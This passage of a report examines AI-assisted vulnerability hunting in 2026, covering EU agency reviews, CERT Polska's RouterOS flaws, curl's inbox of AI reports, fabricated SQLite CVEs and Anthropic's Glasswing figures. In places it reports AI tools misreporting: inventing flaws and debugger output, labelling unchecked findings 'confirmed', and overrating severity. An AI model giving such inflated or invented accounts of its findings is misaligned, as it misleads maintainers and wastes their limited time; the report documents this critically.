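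In the same earlier post, CERT-EU described how HackerOne suspended new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty programme in April 2026, after a mixture of genuine and poor AI-generated reports overwhelmed the people who had to check them and fix the bugs. It advised organisations to validate findings before acting on them and to have a person decide what to disclose. If its staff followed that advice in the joint review, they would have filtered the findings before any maintainer saw them, and the 95% would measure the combined accuracy of the models and the staff.

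### CERT-EU's AI testing system

CERT-EU had been experimenting with AI for some time before the joint report. Its April 2026 post describes a penetration testing system that its AI team had built and tested over the preceding weeks, using publicly available models. In penetration testing, authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The system divides the work among several AI agents, each specialising in one type of vulnerability. They go through the phases of a professional test, from studying the target and its source code to reporting the results, and add what they learn to a shared store of knowledge that the other agents can build on. CERT-EU gives every agent access to the whole test environment and lets it decide how to investigate.

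When the system confirms a finding, it also writes a fix and can propose it to the software's maintainers in their usual format for new code. This could save them time if the fix is good. CERT-EU pointed out that a model's fix can introduce new problems, so someone still has to review and test it, which "remains labour-intensive even when discovery itself is fast".

CERT-EU's results were good but vague. It wrote that the system "consistently identifies real, exploitable vulnerabilities in production-grade applications", and that it had reported all of them to the maintainers through coordinated disclosure. It did not publish the number of applications, findings or false alarms, so "consistently" could mean three successes in three attempts, or 50 in 60. The joint report clearly improves on this, because outsiders can at least work out that maintainers confirmed 84 issues and did not confirm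 four.

The agents in the April work could also interact with a running application, so they could check whether a suspected flaw had any effect in practice. If The Defiant is right that the joint review covered only source code, its reviewers could not have made that check and would have had to rely on the maintainers' knowledge of the code instead. CERT-EU may have used parts of its own system in the joint review, but Zorz mentions only the frontier models and tools such as the Codex plug-in.

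In the April experiment, CERT-EU's team found exploitable flaws with models that anyone could use, and it warned that a well-resourced attacker could build something similar. The reviewers therefore probably did not need access to restricted models to find at least some of the 84 issues, although a stronger model might have found more or produced fewer false alarms.

### The open-source campaign planned for late 2026

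The joint review may have been part of a campaign on open-source software that the EU had planned for late 2026, but neither Zorz nor Fox and Lion mentions the campaign. The timing is close, the words "project" and "maintainer" are more common in open-source work than in commercial software, and reviewers can read open-source code without asking a vendor for it, but these facts don't establish a connection.

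The timing could be evidence against a connection between the review and the campaign planned for the end of the year. To publish 88 verdicts in November, the agencies had to choose the projects, run the models, check the findings, report them privately and wait for the maintainers to reply, so they may well have started before the campaign did. The review could have been a trial run for the campaign, an early part of it, or separate work by the same two agencies.

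Other efforts were under way at the same time. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which Euronews covered on 7 July in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026), is meant to support the safe use of AI and strengthen Europe's cybersecurity. Private groups were working on the same problem. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) described a technology industry racing to secure open-source software, which he called its most exposed systems. A review of open-source projects in the second half of 2026 could easily have come from any of these efforts, or from none.

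If the review was part of the campaign, the campaign's priorities probably determined which 27 projects the agencies examined, and further rounds may follow. A second round on different projects would test the 95% figure much better than recalculating it from the first, especially if the agencies also published how many issues the models flagged and how many their staff discarded before contacting the maintainers.

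## Flaws found and fixed by ENISA and CERT Polska

OpenAI's post of 17 November describes two cases in which an agency used the company's models to find vulnerabilities that users can now fix by updating their software. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in programs that EU institutions run. CERT Polska found six in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. CERT Polska and MikroTik both published notices about these six vulnerabilities, so outsiders can check the Polish case much more closely than ENISA's.

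### ENISA's four vulnerabilities

Neither Zorz nor Fox and Lion names the affected products or gives CVE numbers, severity scores or dates for ENISA's four vulnerabilities. A matching ENISA advisory is hard to find, although one may exist. ENISA's European Vulnerability Database may well contain all four, but readers can't identify them without the product name or CVE number. The vendors could also have announced their fixes without mentioning ENISA or AI.

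The four flaws could therefore be serious ones in an e-mail server or minor ones in a tool for booking meeting rooms. Like NATO, ENISA may want to hide which products its institutions run. But secrecy makes less sense once a fix is public, because the institutions need to know which update to install.

It is unknown whether the four flaws came from the 27-project review. Zorz describes the flaws and the review separately, as does Fox and Lion. Both credit the four flaws to ENISA and OpenAI's models, and the review to two agencies and several developers' models. This is mild evidence that the work was separate. But ENISA's staff could have found the four with an OpenAI model during the joint review, and OpenAI would then have had good reason to mention them on their own. Adding the four to the review's 84 confirmed issues may count some flaws twice.

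It is also unclear which model found the four flaws. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported in September that ENISA was trying OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alongside Anthropic's Mythos 5, but it didn't mention the flaws. An earlier OpenAI model may have found them.

ENISA's *Responsible disclosure policy*, which covers flaws in the agency's own systems, requires anyone who finds one with an automated tool, including AI, to send a working demonstration and explain how they validated it. ENISA rejects raw scanner output. It probably held its own four findings to a similar standard before it contacted the vendors, though the policy doesn't require it to. The fixes are better evidence that the flaws were real, since a vendor has little reason to release a fix for a flaw that doesn't exist.

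### CERT Polska's six vulnerabilities in RouterOS

MikroTik is a Latvian maker of routers, which pass traffic between networks. An attacker who controls a router can watch or redirect its traffic and may be able to reach the computers behind it. CERT Polska credits the discoveries to one of its researchers, Sławomir Rozbicki, and lists the affected and fixed versions for each flaw. The table gives the consequences and fixes, with severity scores for the three flaws the agency called most important.

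| CVE | What an attacker could do | Severity (out of 10) | Versions with a complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-67276 | Log in as another user | 9.2 | 7.23.4, 7.24.2 |
| CVE-2026-86060 | Gain full administrator rights | 9.2 | 6.49.21, 7.23.4, 7.24.2 |
| CVE-2026-67277 | Read parts of the device's memory or make it restart | 8.8 | 6.49.21, 7.23.4, 7.24.2 |
| CVE-2026-67279 | Run commands without logging in | – | 6.49.21, 7.23.4, 7.24.2 |
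| CVE-2026-67281 | Read protected files, including stored passwords | – | 7.23.4, 7.24.2 |
| CVE-2026-67278 | Pose as a trusted server | – | 7.23.6, 7.24.3 |

The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre gives the same three scores in its advisory (NCSC-NL, 2026) and specifies that they follow version 4 of the common scoring system. *OpenAI and NASK Sign AI Safety Partnership* (Mills, 2026) called all six flaws critical, but CERT Polska uses that word for only two.

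Attackers were combining two of the flaws, CVE-2026-67279 and CVE-2026-86060, to take over routers. CERT Polska's first notice did not identify the pair by number, probably to avoid helping more attackers, and this seems to have caused some confusion. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026) cited public reports that attackers were exploiting three of the flaws. Those were the three that CERT Polska had described as the most important, and only one of them belongs to the pair.

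The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added CVE-2026-86060 and CVE-2026-67277 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 10 September, but didn't add CVE-2026-67279 until 25 September. By then MikroTik's *September 2026 vulnerability* (2026) had identified CVE-2026-67279 as the flaw that attackers were using. The delay probably did little harm, because the same update fixes both flaws in the pair.

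### From discovery to a working fix

CERT Polska's first notice doesn't include the dates of the discoveries or of the agency's report to MikroTik. Mills wrote that the agency gained access to OpenAI's cyber models in July 2026 and found the flaws in September. September seems too late because the Canadian advisory lists the fixed versions as of 3 September, which would have left MikroTik about two days to receive the reports and to write and test fixes for several branches of RouterOS. CERT Polska more likely found most of the flaws in July or August. If Mills is right about July, at most about nine weeks passed between the agency's first access to the models and the first fixed versions.

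The fixes probably came slightly too late for some users. CERT Polska traced successful attacks back to at least 2 September, one day before the Canadian advisory's date for the fixed versions. Mills's statement that MikroTik patched the flaws before anyone exploited them is therefore probably wrong. It is unclear how the attackers knew about the flaws. They may have found them independently, or somebody may have leaked them.

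CERT Polska published its CVE entries on 5 September, earlier than planned, because MikroTik's fixed software was already public and outsiders had begun to work out from it what the company had repaired. Waiting would have left administrators uninformed without preventing attackers from learning about the flaws. MikroTik also sent a warning, for the first time, to the phones of people who had installed its app.

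On the same day, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for exposed devices, counted at least 122,500 MikroTik devices whose remote log-in service anyone on the internet could reach, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication*. Shadowserver did not check which devices had the flaws, so the figure does not show how many were vulnerable or had been hijacked.

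CERT Polska reported that the new versions prevent the attacks it had observed, but didn't specify who confirmed this. The finding covers only the two flaws attackers were combining. MikroTik's first fix for another of the six flaws, CVE-2026-67278, was incomplete. Robert Żegleń, whom CERT Polska thanks in its advisory, reported the problem, and MikroTik completed the fix in versions 7.23.6 and 7.24.3. An administrator who installed 7.23.4 in early September and then stopped updating would have been safe from the observed attacks but still exposed to CVE-2026-67278.

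The same could be true of ENISA's four. Vendors have published fixes for all of them, but no public information shows whether anyone tested those fixes or whether a vendor later had to correct one.

Updating also doesn't remove an intruder already inside, so MikroTik built a check into the fixed versions. When a router starts, RouterOS looks for known signs of unauthorised changes, disables the suspicious settings it recognises and marks the device as "Flagged". CERT Polska warned that the check finds only some traces, so an unflagged router may still have been broken into. It advised administrators to isolate a router that shows signs of intrusion, save the evidence, restore the factory settings and change the passwords.

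### Testing on real systems

CERT Polska's researchers chose which parts of RouterOS to study and supervised the work. They built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines, wrote rules for safe testing and gave the models documentation about the system. An AI agent then set up and restored the test machines, read technical standards and code, and wrote scripts to check suspected flaws. The researchers assessed the impact of each flaw.

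A suspected flaw had to pass several checks before the team accepted it. The team first confirmed it on a real RouterOS system, because code that looks dangerous may be harmless when it runs. It also ran negative controls, tests in which the effect should not appear. If a router also restarts during the control, for example, the supposed flaw is probably not the cause. The team then repeated the test on a machine in a clean state, in case something left over from an earlier experiment had produced the result. Finally, the team worked out what an attacker would gain, which a successful test may not show.

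CERT Polska demonstrated an effect on a working system, which is stronger evidence of danger than a maintainer's confirmation alone, because that may establish only that the code is wrong. Researchers at a group called Tolmo independently reproduced the takeover, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH*, so the result doesn't depend on CERT Polska's laboratory. The real attacks left little doubt that the two flaws they used were dangerous.

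Testing still can't replace the maintainer's judgement. A test shows what software does in one version and configuration, while a maintainer can tell whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere. Repairs also need testing, because even a maintainer who understands a flaw can repair it badly, as MikroTik's incomplete fix showed.

The Polish case is weaker evidence about how often AI tools are right. CERT Polska doesn't say in its notice how many suspected flaws failed its checks, but it lists "eliminating false conclusions" among the most laborious parts of the project. The six real flaws might have come from ten suggestions by the models or from 600. CERT Polska's work does show that at least some of the six were very dangerous, whereas the EU review gives a confirmation rate without showing how dangerous the issues were.

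An agency could combine the two approaches, but it would take a lot of work. To test the 88 issues as thoroughly, ENISA and CERT-EU might have needed a separate laboratory for each of the 27 projects, and CERT Polska found that designing a safe laboratory was one of the most laborious steps. Testing only 20 confirmed issues, chosen at random, would take less work. If 15 of them had a harmful effect on a running system, the agencies could roughly estimate how many of the other 64 confirmed issues would too.

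### How much the models contributed

Zorz writes that CERT Polska used OpenAI's models "to help find" the six vulnerabilities, which could describe very different contributions. A model might have proposed a flaw that nobody on the team had thought of, or a researcher might have already suspected the flaw and had the model write a script to check it. CERT Polska's notice names two models, GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6-sol, but doesn't specify which was used for each flaw or who first suspected it.

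Measuring the models' contribution requires knowing what the same team would have found without them. In the same time, the researchers alone might have found five of the six flaws, or only one. The models would have added one flaw in the first case and five in the second, and "helped find six" would be accurate in both. If the researchers would eventually have found all six, the models saved time, which could matter a great deal when attackers are looking for the same flaws.

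CERT Polska wrote that the models "significantly accelerated analysis and hypothesis exploration" but did not replace the researchers' work in preparing the laboratory, choosing research directions and verifying results. It also stressed that the findings did not come from a single instruction to a model. The agency has less reason than OpenAI to exaggerate what the models did, although it may emphasise its own staff's part.

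The age of the flaws may be evidence that the models made a difference in finding them. CERT Polska lists three of the six, including both that attackers combined, as affecting versions back to RouterOS 6.0, which MikroTik released in 2013. If those ranges are exact, the three flaws had survived about 13 years of human scrutiny. But MikroTik doesn't publish its source code, and perhaps few outsiders had ever searched RouterOS so systematically. A well-equipped laboratory and two months of skilled work might have been enough without AI. The attackers knew about two of the flaws, but this doesn't show that people could find them unaided, since the attackers may have used AI too.

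A fairer test would be to give two equally skilled teams the same product and the same number of weeks, and let only one of them use the models. A cheaper test would be to rerun the models on an old version of RouterOS without guidance from researchers and count how many of the six flaws they found. That second test works only with models whose training ended before September 2026, because a newer model could have learned about the flaws from CERT Polska's notices.

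It is also unclear how much of this result can be credited to Daybreak. CERT Polska says it got access through another OpenAI scheme, the Government and Trust Agency Collaboration programme, and its notice doesn't mention Daybreak. The two schemes may overlap, or OpenAI may have moved its government users from one to the other.

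## What curl's maintainers and the CVE catalogue receive from AI users

ENISA, CERT-EU and CERT Polska chose which software to examine, and their staff could discard weak findings before anyone else saw them. Maintainers also receive AI-assisted reports from members of the public, who may not have checked them. The team that maintains curl, a program for transferring data over networks, has published unusually detailed figures on such reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and servers, so a serious flaw in it could affect almost anyone who uses a computer.

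### From invented flaws to real ones

Most public reports were wrong even before AI became common. In spring 2025 Stenberg, posting as bagder, summed up six years of curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Of 520 reports, the team had confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities (15%) and classed 104 as ordinary bugs (20%). It had marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a model. The other 327 were not applicable for various reasons.

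Slop reports multiplied during 2025, and the share of all reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%, Stenberg wrote when he announced the end of the bounty. In his October 2026 slides, he takes apart one example, in which the reporter described a crash in a function that doesn't exist and included made-up output from a debugging tool. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025, the team received 12 reports through HackerOne in one week and confirmed none of them.

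AI also produced useful results that year. *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) reported that the curl team had worked through 809 potential issues from ZeroPath and Aisle, two companies whose AI tools analyse code. About 15% were real problems, a poor rate that still gave curl roughly 120 fixes.

Stenberg's team ended the bounty on 1 February 2026, which removed the financial reason for sending junk. It moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, regretted this, and went back on 1 March without restoring the payments. The number of reports fell at first. By late April it had doubled again, and the reports were now mostly good. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) uses its title as the name for this new era. The confirmed rate had returned to 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. This autumn Stenberg wrote that slop reports had been "practically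 gone" since spring, and that people had used AI in all of the hundreds of reports from the last few months.

Ending the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 recorded that slop was already arriving in the GitHub inbox less than two weeks after the payments stopped. A Mastodon poll found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, and not all of them had changed their rules when curl did. Better models are a more likely cause. Reporters now often send a working demonstration of the flaw. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of their job, but Stenberg says it is now "just a prompt or two".

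### Reports and verdicts in 2026

In late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. That was double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl up 2026 summary*. The most recent exact rates come from his posts, because his October slides show September's rates only as charts. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with nine published in all of 2025.

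Ordinary bugs made up about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received in 2026 before November. If the share confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed near April's 15–16%, a little under 60% of reports described a real problem. The rest would include duplicates, misunderstandings and complaints about documented behaviour.

On 5 November, curl's maintainers received an automated e-mail reporting 45 vulnerabilities. It came from OSS-Scanner, a service Anthropic uses to search important open-source projects for flaws, which the team had signed up for a few days earlier. The maintainers judged that five of the reports were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. In the remaining report, the scanner had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

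| Batch | Number | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Real problems of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports, six years to spring 2025 | 520 | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| Public reports, 2026 | Hundreds | About 15% (April) | About 43% | Just under 60% |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 80% | 91% |

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The EU's 95% is close to the 91% of OSS-Scanner findings that were real problems but far from the 11% that were vulnerabilities. With batches this small, chance could explain the difference between 95% and 91%. The press accounts don't rule out that maintainers in the EU review confirmed any genuine mistake in their code, not only vulnerabilities. If so, the two searches may have had much the same result. Stenberg concluded that Anthropic's findings were of high quality but that it was "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

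curl's experience also gives a rough idea of how many of the EU's 84 confirmed issues might be vulnerabilities. If they divided as the OSS-Scanner findings did, there would be about ten. If they divided as curl's public reports did in the six years to spring 2025, there would be 36. The true number could lie outside this range, because curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world and the EU's 27 projects may include neglected code with worse flaws.

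A report can also call vulnerabilities "confirmed" before a project's maintainers have checked them. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and sent the team a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", though nobody on the team had confirmed any of them. After some hours of work, the maintainers agreed with one. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were shortcomings that the documentation already mentioned. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms, so the model was much better at finding mistakes than at judging their consequences.

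That judgement is hard for people too. In April Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability, then decided that "this is just a bug" (*Daniel's week*, 18 April 2026). In another case, a reporter found a mistake in how curl checks a website's certificate, which could matter only if a user connected to a kind of address that the internet's naming system forbids. The team fixed the mistake but refused to issue a CVE, because in practice hardly anyone could be in danger. The reporter appealed in February to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked curl for its reasons again in May and in June, and agreed with the team on 24 June.

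The curl team refuses such cases because curl is so widely installed that each new CVE sends security staff around the world looking for affected copies and installing updates. Stenberg thinks maintainers should not cause that work for a purely theoretical danger. This autumn the team raised its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, which may explain part of the drop to 11%. For example, if the team would have accepted ten of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier, the rate for the same 45 findings would have been 33%.

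AI tools can find serious flaws in curl. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS-Scanner, reported a flaw that the curl team confirmed within hours and rated high, the second most serious of its four levels. curl had published only two others at that level since 2021. The team moved its next release forward by two weeks to deliver the fix, and published it on 14 October with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

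### Who sends the reports

Anyone can report a flaw to curl, and most people who do have never sent the project anything before. Some are professionals with decades of experience, and others may be using a model to look for flaws for the first time. ENISA and CERT-EU have trained staff and reputations to protect, so their reports should be more accurate than the public's even if everyone uses the same models.

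Aisle's record with curl suggests that sustained expert work can make a large difference. Its tools contributed to the list of 809 potential issues, most of which came to nothing. Its engineers then spent much of a year working with curl's maintainers, and the collaboration has led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found in curl. Stenberg credits the findings to "a team of skilled humans" as well as the tools. The tools also improved over that period, so the engineers' work doesn't explain all of the difference.

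Expert attention doesn't guarantee that a high share of findings will be vulnerabilities, though. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of examining curl's code in a collaboration with OpenAI, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. A week later the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026. Stenberg also names OpenAI's Codex Security, which the EU reviewers used in plug-in form, as one of the three main AI tools that scanned curl before May. Those tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. "Probably a dozen or more" of the bugs were vulnerabilities, or very roughly one in 20.

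### Hours of work and repeated reports

For each real flaw, curl's team has to judge and fix the mistake, work out which version introduced it, draft a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter. Stenberg puts the effort at "hours to days per issue". Good reports take longer than bad ones, because a maintainer can quickly look up whether a function exists but may need a day to settle a plausible claim about an unusual combination of settings. At one report a day and eight hours each, the work would take 56 hours a week. Stenberg normally works 50 hours a week on curl, and that time is also meant for writing software.

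AI has made reports more numerous and longer. They now typically run to hundreds of lines and explain the same thing several times. Many include a suggested fix, but in the November batch the maintainers usually had to write their own. When Stenberg described that batch, 11 of its 41 real problems had not yet been fixed.

Finding flaws has become far cheaper than judging them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells application security tools. An AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which Contrast priced at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast has an interest in making unfiltered scans look wasteful, but even at five minutes per finding, the review would cost more than $21,000.

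Duplicate reports add to the maintainers' work. When many people run similar models on the same public code, several will find the same flaw, and each will send a long report about it. Someone who scans the latest release may also report a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed in the development version. A duplicate usually takes less time to handle than a new report, but a maintainer has to understand it well enough to recognise it, and two models may describe the same flaw quite differently.

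Duplicates can also lower a confirmation rate. If ten people reported the same vulnerability and the maintainers confirmed the first report and closed the other nine as duplicates, the rate would be 10%, although all ten were right. Two agencies working together can merge their duplicates before they contact anyone. This may explain some of the gap between curl's rates and the EU's.

Even if every report were perfect, the number of reports would still be a problem. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper by six authors for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They think AI contributions may improve as models do, but note that a person still has to assess each one, often in a project without reliable funding.

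### Closed inboxes and OpenAI's advice

From 1 July to 3 August 2026, the curl team accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Several other projects followed its example. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the team's best decision in a long while, because it let the maintainers rest and return to neglected work. He doubted that attackers had gained anything from it, but he didn't know.

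The team had expected many reports when it reopened. The first came after half an hour, but only seven arrived that week, and the team confirmed one, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026. At the spring rate, people would have sent more than 30 reports during the pause. Most of these people evidently did not save their findings for August. They may have turned to other projects, or lost interest when the team stopped taking reports.

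The reports kept coming through the autumn, so on 26 October curl moved all reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker, where outsiders can help assess them. More serious reports stay private. Stenberg accepts that attackers can read the tracker too and gain a little time to exploit the minor flaws. The change may reduce duplicates, because reporters can now check whether someone has already reported the same problem.

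The day after curl's change, Michael Aiello, who leads Daybreak at OpenAI, told a conference in Washington that a maintainer would not respond to "hundreds and hundreds" of AI-generated submissions and that some maintainers had stopped taking them, Otto reported. Aiello thought most of the reports were probably about real bugs, but that the harder question was whether those bugs were critical or worth a maintainer's time. His view agrees well with curl's figures.

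Aiello advised people to verify the quality of a finding before sending it, write a report that one person can read and digest, and spend their own resources on coordinating the disclosure. Stenberg's advice is similar but more specific. He wants reports to open with a short paragraph written by a human, which he regards as a test of whether the reporter understands the flaw. He also asks for a working demonstration, a proposed fix and the earliest affected version, which the maintainers would otherwise have to produce themselves.

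OpenAI's programme for open-source projects pairs its models with security research organisations, which often contact the maintainers before sending anything. By late October these organisations had developed and tested 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458, or 69%. Some of the rest may still have been awaiting a decision. Individual reporters could follow most of Aiello's advice, but few have the staff to coordinate a disclosure with every company that ships the affected software.

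### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

The curl team can reject a bad report before it does any harm. JFrog examined 55 flaws reported by one GitHub account and found that 54 were invented. Those 54 reached the public record in late July 2026 because nobody who knew the software had looked at them. Many of the account's advisories were about SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Even the one real bug had unverified details in its CVE entry, according to JFrog's account of the case, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026).

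Berger's post describes how JFrog's researchers checked six of the SQLite entries. They compared each description with the source code of the version it named, built that version in a clean environment and ran the supplied demonstration, which never caused a crash. One entry cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. Two attributed the flaw to functions added after the version they named, and another listed a later release as fixing a file that had not changed.

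JFrog sells products that check software for vulnerabilities, so it benefits when companies stop trusting raw catalogue entries. But anyone can check its finding by counting the lines in a public file, and others reached the same conclusion independently. Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, wrote on the project's forum the day before Berger's post that a random sample had turned up no valid entries. The evidence that a model wrote the advisories is weaker because it rests partly on an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes. That uncertainty doesn't affect the finding that the flaws are fictitious.

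MITRE lets anyone request a CVE number through a public form, and it assigned numbers to the batch without contacting SQLite's developers, according to *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026). The US National Vulnerability Database then marked several entries as critical, and CISA did the same in its additions to the records. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, gave one of the invented flaws the maximum severity of 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later. Staff at the national database used to analyse new entries by hand but cut back in February 2024, when they could no longer keep up. Berger points out that no stage of this process now requires anyone to reproduce the flaw.

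*Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that many bodies that assign CVE numbers for other people's software work on "the honor system". They trust requesters to have verified the flaw, because they often lack the money or the technical means to check. A CVE number from such a body shows that somebody submitted a plausible description. A severity score adds little evidence that the flaw is real, since analysts can score a description without knowing whether it is true.

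MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, within a week of the first entries. Hipp attributed this to pressure from other organisations and complained that MITRE ignored SQLite's own developers. Before the rejection, companies' automatic systems may have opened urgent repair jobs for flaws that did not exist. Berger was more worried about AI agents that repair software, because they might change sound code in response to a false entry. The catalogue grows by tens of thousands of entries a year, so one batch from one account is weak evidence about the rest of it.

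Stenberg had stopped seeing invented reports months before this batch appeared. The difference may be due to who read the reports. When someone sends curl a fabricated flaw, a maintainer who knows the code replies, and the team publishes the exchange. People who used MITRE's form could get an official CVE number without such an exchange.

Maintainers can gain control over the CVEs for their own software by becoming a CVE numbering authority, as NCIA did for its findings. curl's team has done this, and Stenberg reports that it ended bogus CVEs for the program. A project that assigns its own CVEs could also hide an embarrassing flaw, so reporters can appeal to MITRE. When a forum member suggested that SQLite follow curl's example, Hipp looked at the instructions and replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process."

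## Confirmation and repair in three larger searches

curl's figures cover only the reports its maintainers received, so they don't show how many findings a searcher discarded first. Anthropic has published counts for almost every stage of a far larger search, from the possible flaws a model first flagged to the fixes released. OpenAI and the UK government have published fewer numbers about their searches.

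### Project Glasswing's estimate of 6,202 serious flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was keeping from the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In October Anthropic merged the project with another access programme and created three access tiers, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

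The partners search their own software. After a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but Anthropic gave no total of how many they had fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the other part of the project, in which Anthropic searches open-source software and reports what it finds to maintainers.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 potential issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

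Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and projected that nearly 3,900 were real and serious. People had confirmed 1,094 by then. The projection is reasonable if the firms checked a typical sample, but it has since circulated as a count. *Security and Vendor response* (Saini, 2026) notes that IBM, which sells a service for fixing open-source flaws, says Mythos Preview identified 3,900 serious vulnerabilities.

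### Anthropic's figures for November

Anthropic's latest figures are from 2 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still used them on 30 November. Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard, including every distinct crash or suspicion its models produced. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and judged 6,009 of those (94.2%) to be real.

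Maintainers had received 5,087 reports across 680 projects, but the firms had independently checked only 1,862 of them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The 94.2% therefore doesn't apply to nearly two-thirds of the reports. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how OSS-Scanner now sends reports without this check to projects that opt in, as curl did.

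Anthropic also left more than 4,000 of the findings that firms confirmed unreported. Somebody else had already reported some of these flaws. For many others, Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to write to the maintainers. Maintainers can therefore remain unaware of a real flaw for months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

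Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings in the rate. "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because the affected code is rarely reachable. Anthropic calls the number of confirmed findings only one proxy for impact and considers patches a more reliable one, though they take longer to appear.

Three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, including the number of reports sent to maintainers. Anthropic had discovered that many of the findings it had reported duplicated other findings of its own, so it had probably reported the same flaw to some maintainers more than once. It had marked two findings as duplicates by September and more than 1,600 by November.

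Claude, the family of models to which Mythos belongs, also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among published findings that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had published advisories for most of these flaws, so the gap may be different for other findings.

### How many Glasswing findings maintainers have fixed

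By 2 November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629, or 12% of the total. Garrity tracks the project for the security data company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, and calls this "a staggering failure".

Cornelißen found that the two numbers measure different things. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. The 629 also include fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. In a September post, Garrity gave the dashboard's total as 421, so by that measure maintainers fixed another 208 flaws in about two months. The larger figure is probably closer to the true number of fixes, but outsiders can't check all of it because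 Anthropic names a project only when the private disclosure period ends.

Until then, a ledger entry contains little more than a severity rating and a hash, a code calculated from the details of the finding. Anyone can later recalculate the code to check that Anthropic didn't alter the details. This partly answers the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. A hash proves that Anthropic wrote down a finding by a certain time, but not that the flaw is real.

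In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual limit for keeping a flaw private. Anthropic had probably missed some fixes that maintainers released without an advisory. Maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The first reason is now much weaker. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them in more than five months. The true share is probably lower, since some of the patches must be for newer reports. It could be higher if Anthropic later removed many of the 1,596 as duplicates or missed many of the fixes.

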